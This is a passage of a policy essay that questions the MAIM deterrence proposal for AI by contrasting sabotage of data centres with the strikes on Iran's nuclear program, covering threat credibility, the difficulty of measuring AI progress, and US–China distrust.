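Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran was a much easier target than either leading AI power would be. It had no nuclear weapons, and within days of each attack its enemies could fly over much of the country. Even so, it inflicted losses that persuaded the American president not to resume the bombing. China or the United States could inflict far greater losses in response to an attack on its data centres. Carrying out a threat of open attack was only sometimes worthwhile against Iran, so such a threat is less believable against either of them.

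The contest was also one-sided, because Iran could fire missiles at Israel but could not stop Israeli or American nuclear programs that had succeeded decades earlier. The Iranian case therefore offers little evidence about the dangers that would arise if two AI powers could each sabotage the other's unfinished project.

Uranium is also much easier to measure than progress in AI. Netanyahu's red line could be expressed in kilograms at a stated level of enrichment, and inspectors could weigh what Iran had, though the two sides still disagreed over whether oxide counted. There is no comparable measure of how close an AI system is to superintelligence. Uranium stays in one place until somebody moves it, and it cannot be copied. After the bombing the IAEA lost track of 440.9 kilograms, but it still knew the maximum Iran could have hidden. An attack on a data centre could leave outsiders unsure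 how many copies of a model had survived, or where.

Hiding equipment after an attack would help an AI program less than a nuclear one, which favors the side making the threat. Uranium in a sealed tunnel remains useful indefinitely, but hidden chips are useless without power and cooling, and newer chips soon outperform them. An AI builder that hid its chips would fall behind for as long as they stayed switched off.

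The record of broken assurances may carry over to AI most directly, since it has little to do with uranium. China's leaders have seen the United States leave an agreement that Iran was keeping, then twice attack Iran during negotiations. They would have reason to doubt an American promise not to sabotage a Chinese AI project that stopped, or to take advantage of the halt. China's nuclear weapons make a similar attack much less likely, but they would not protect it from covert sabotage or from falling behind while the United States continued its own AI work.
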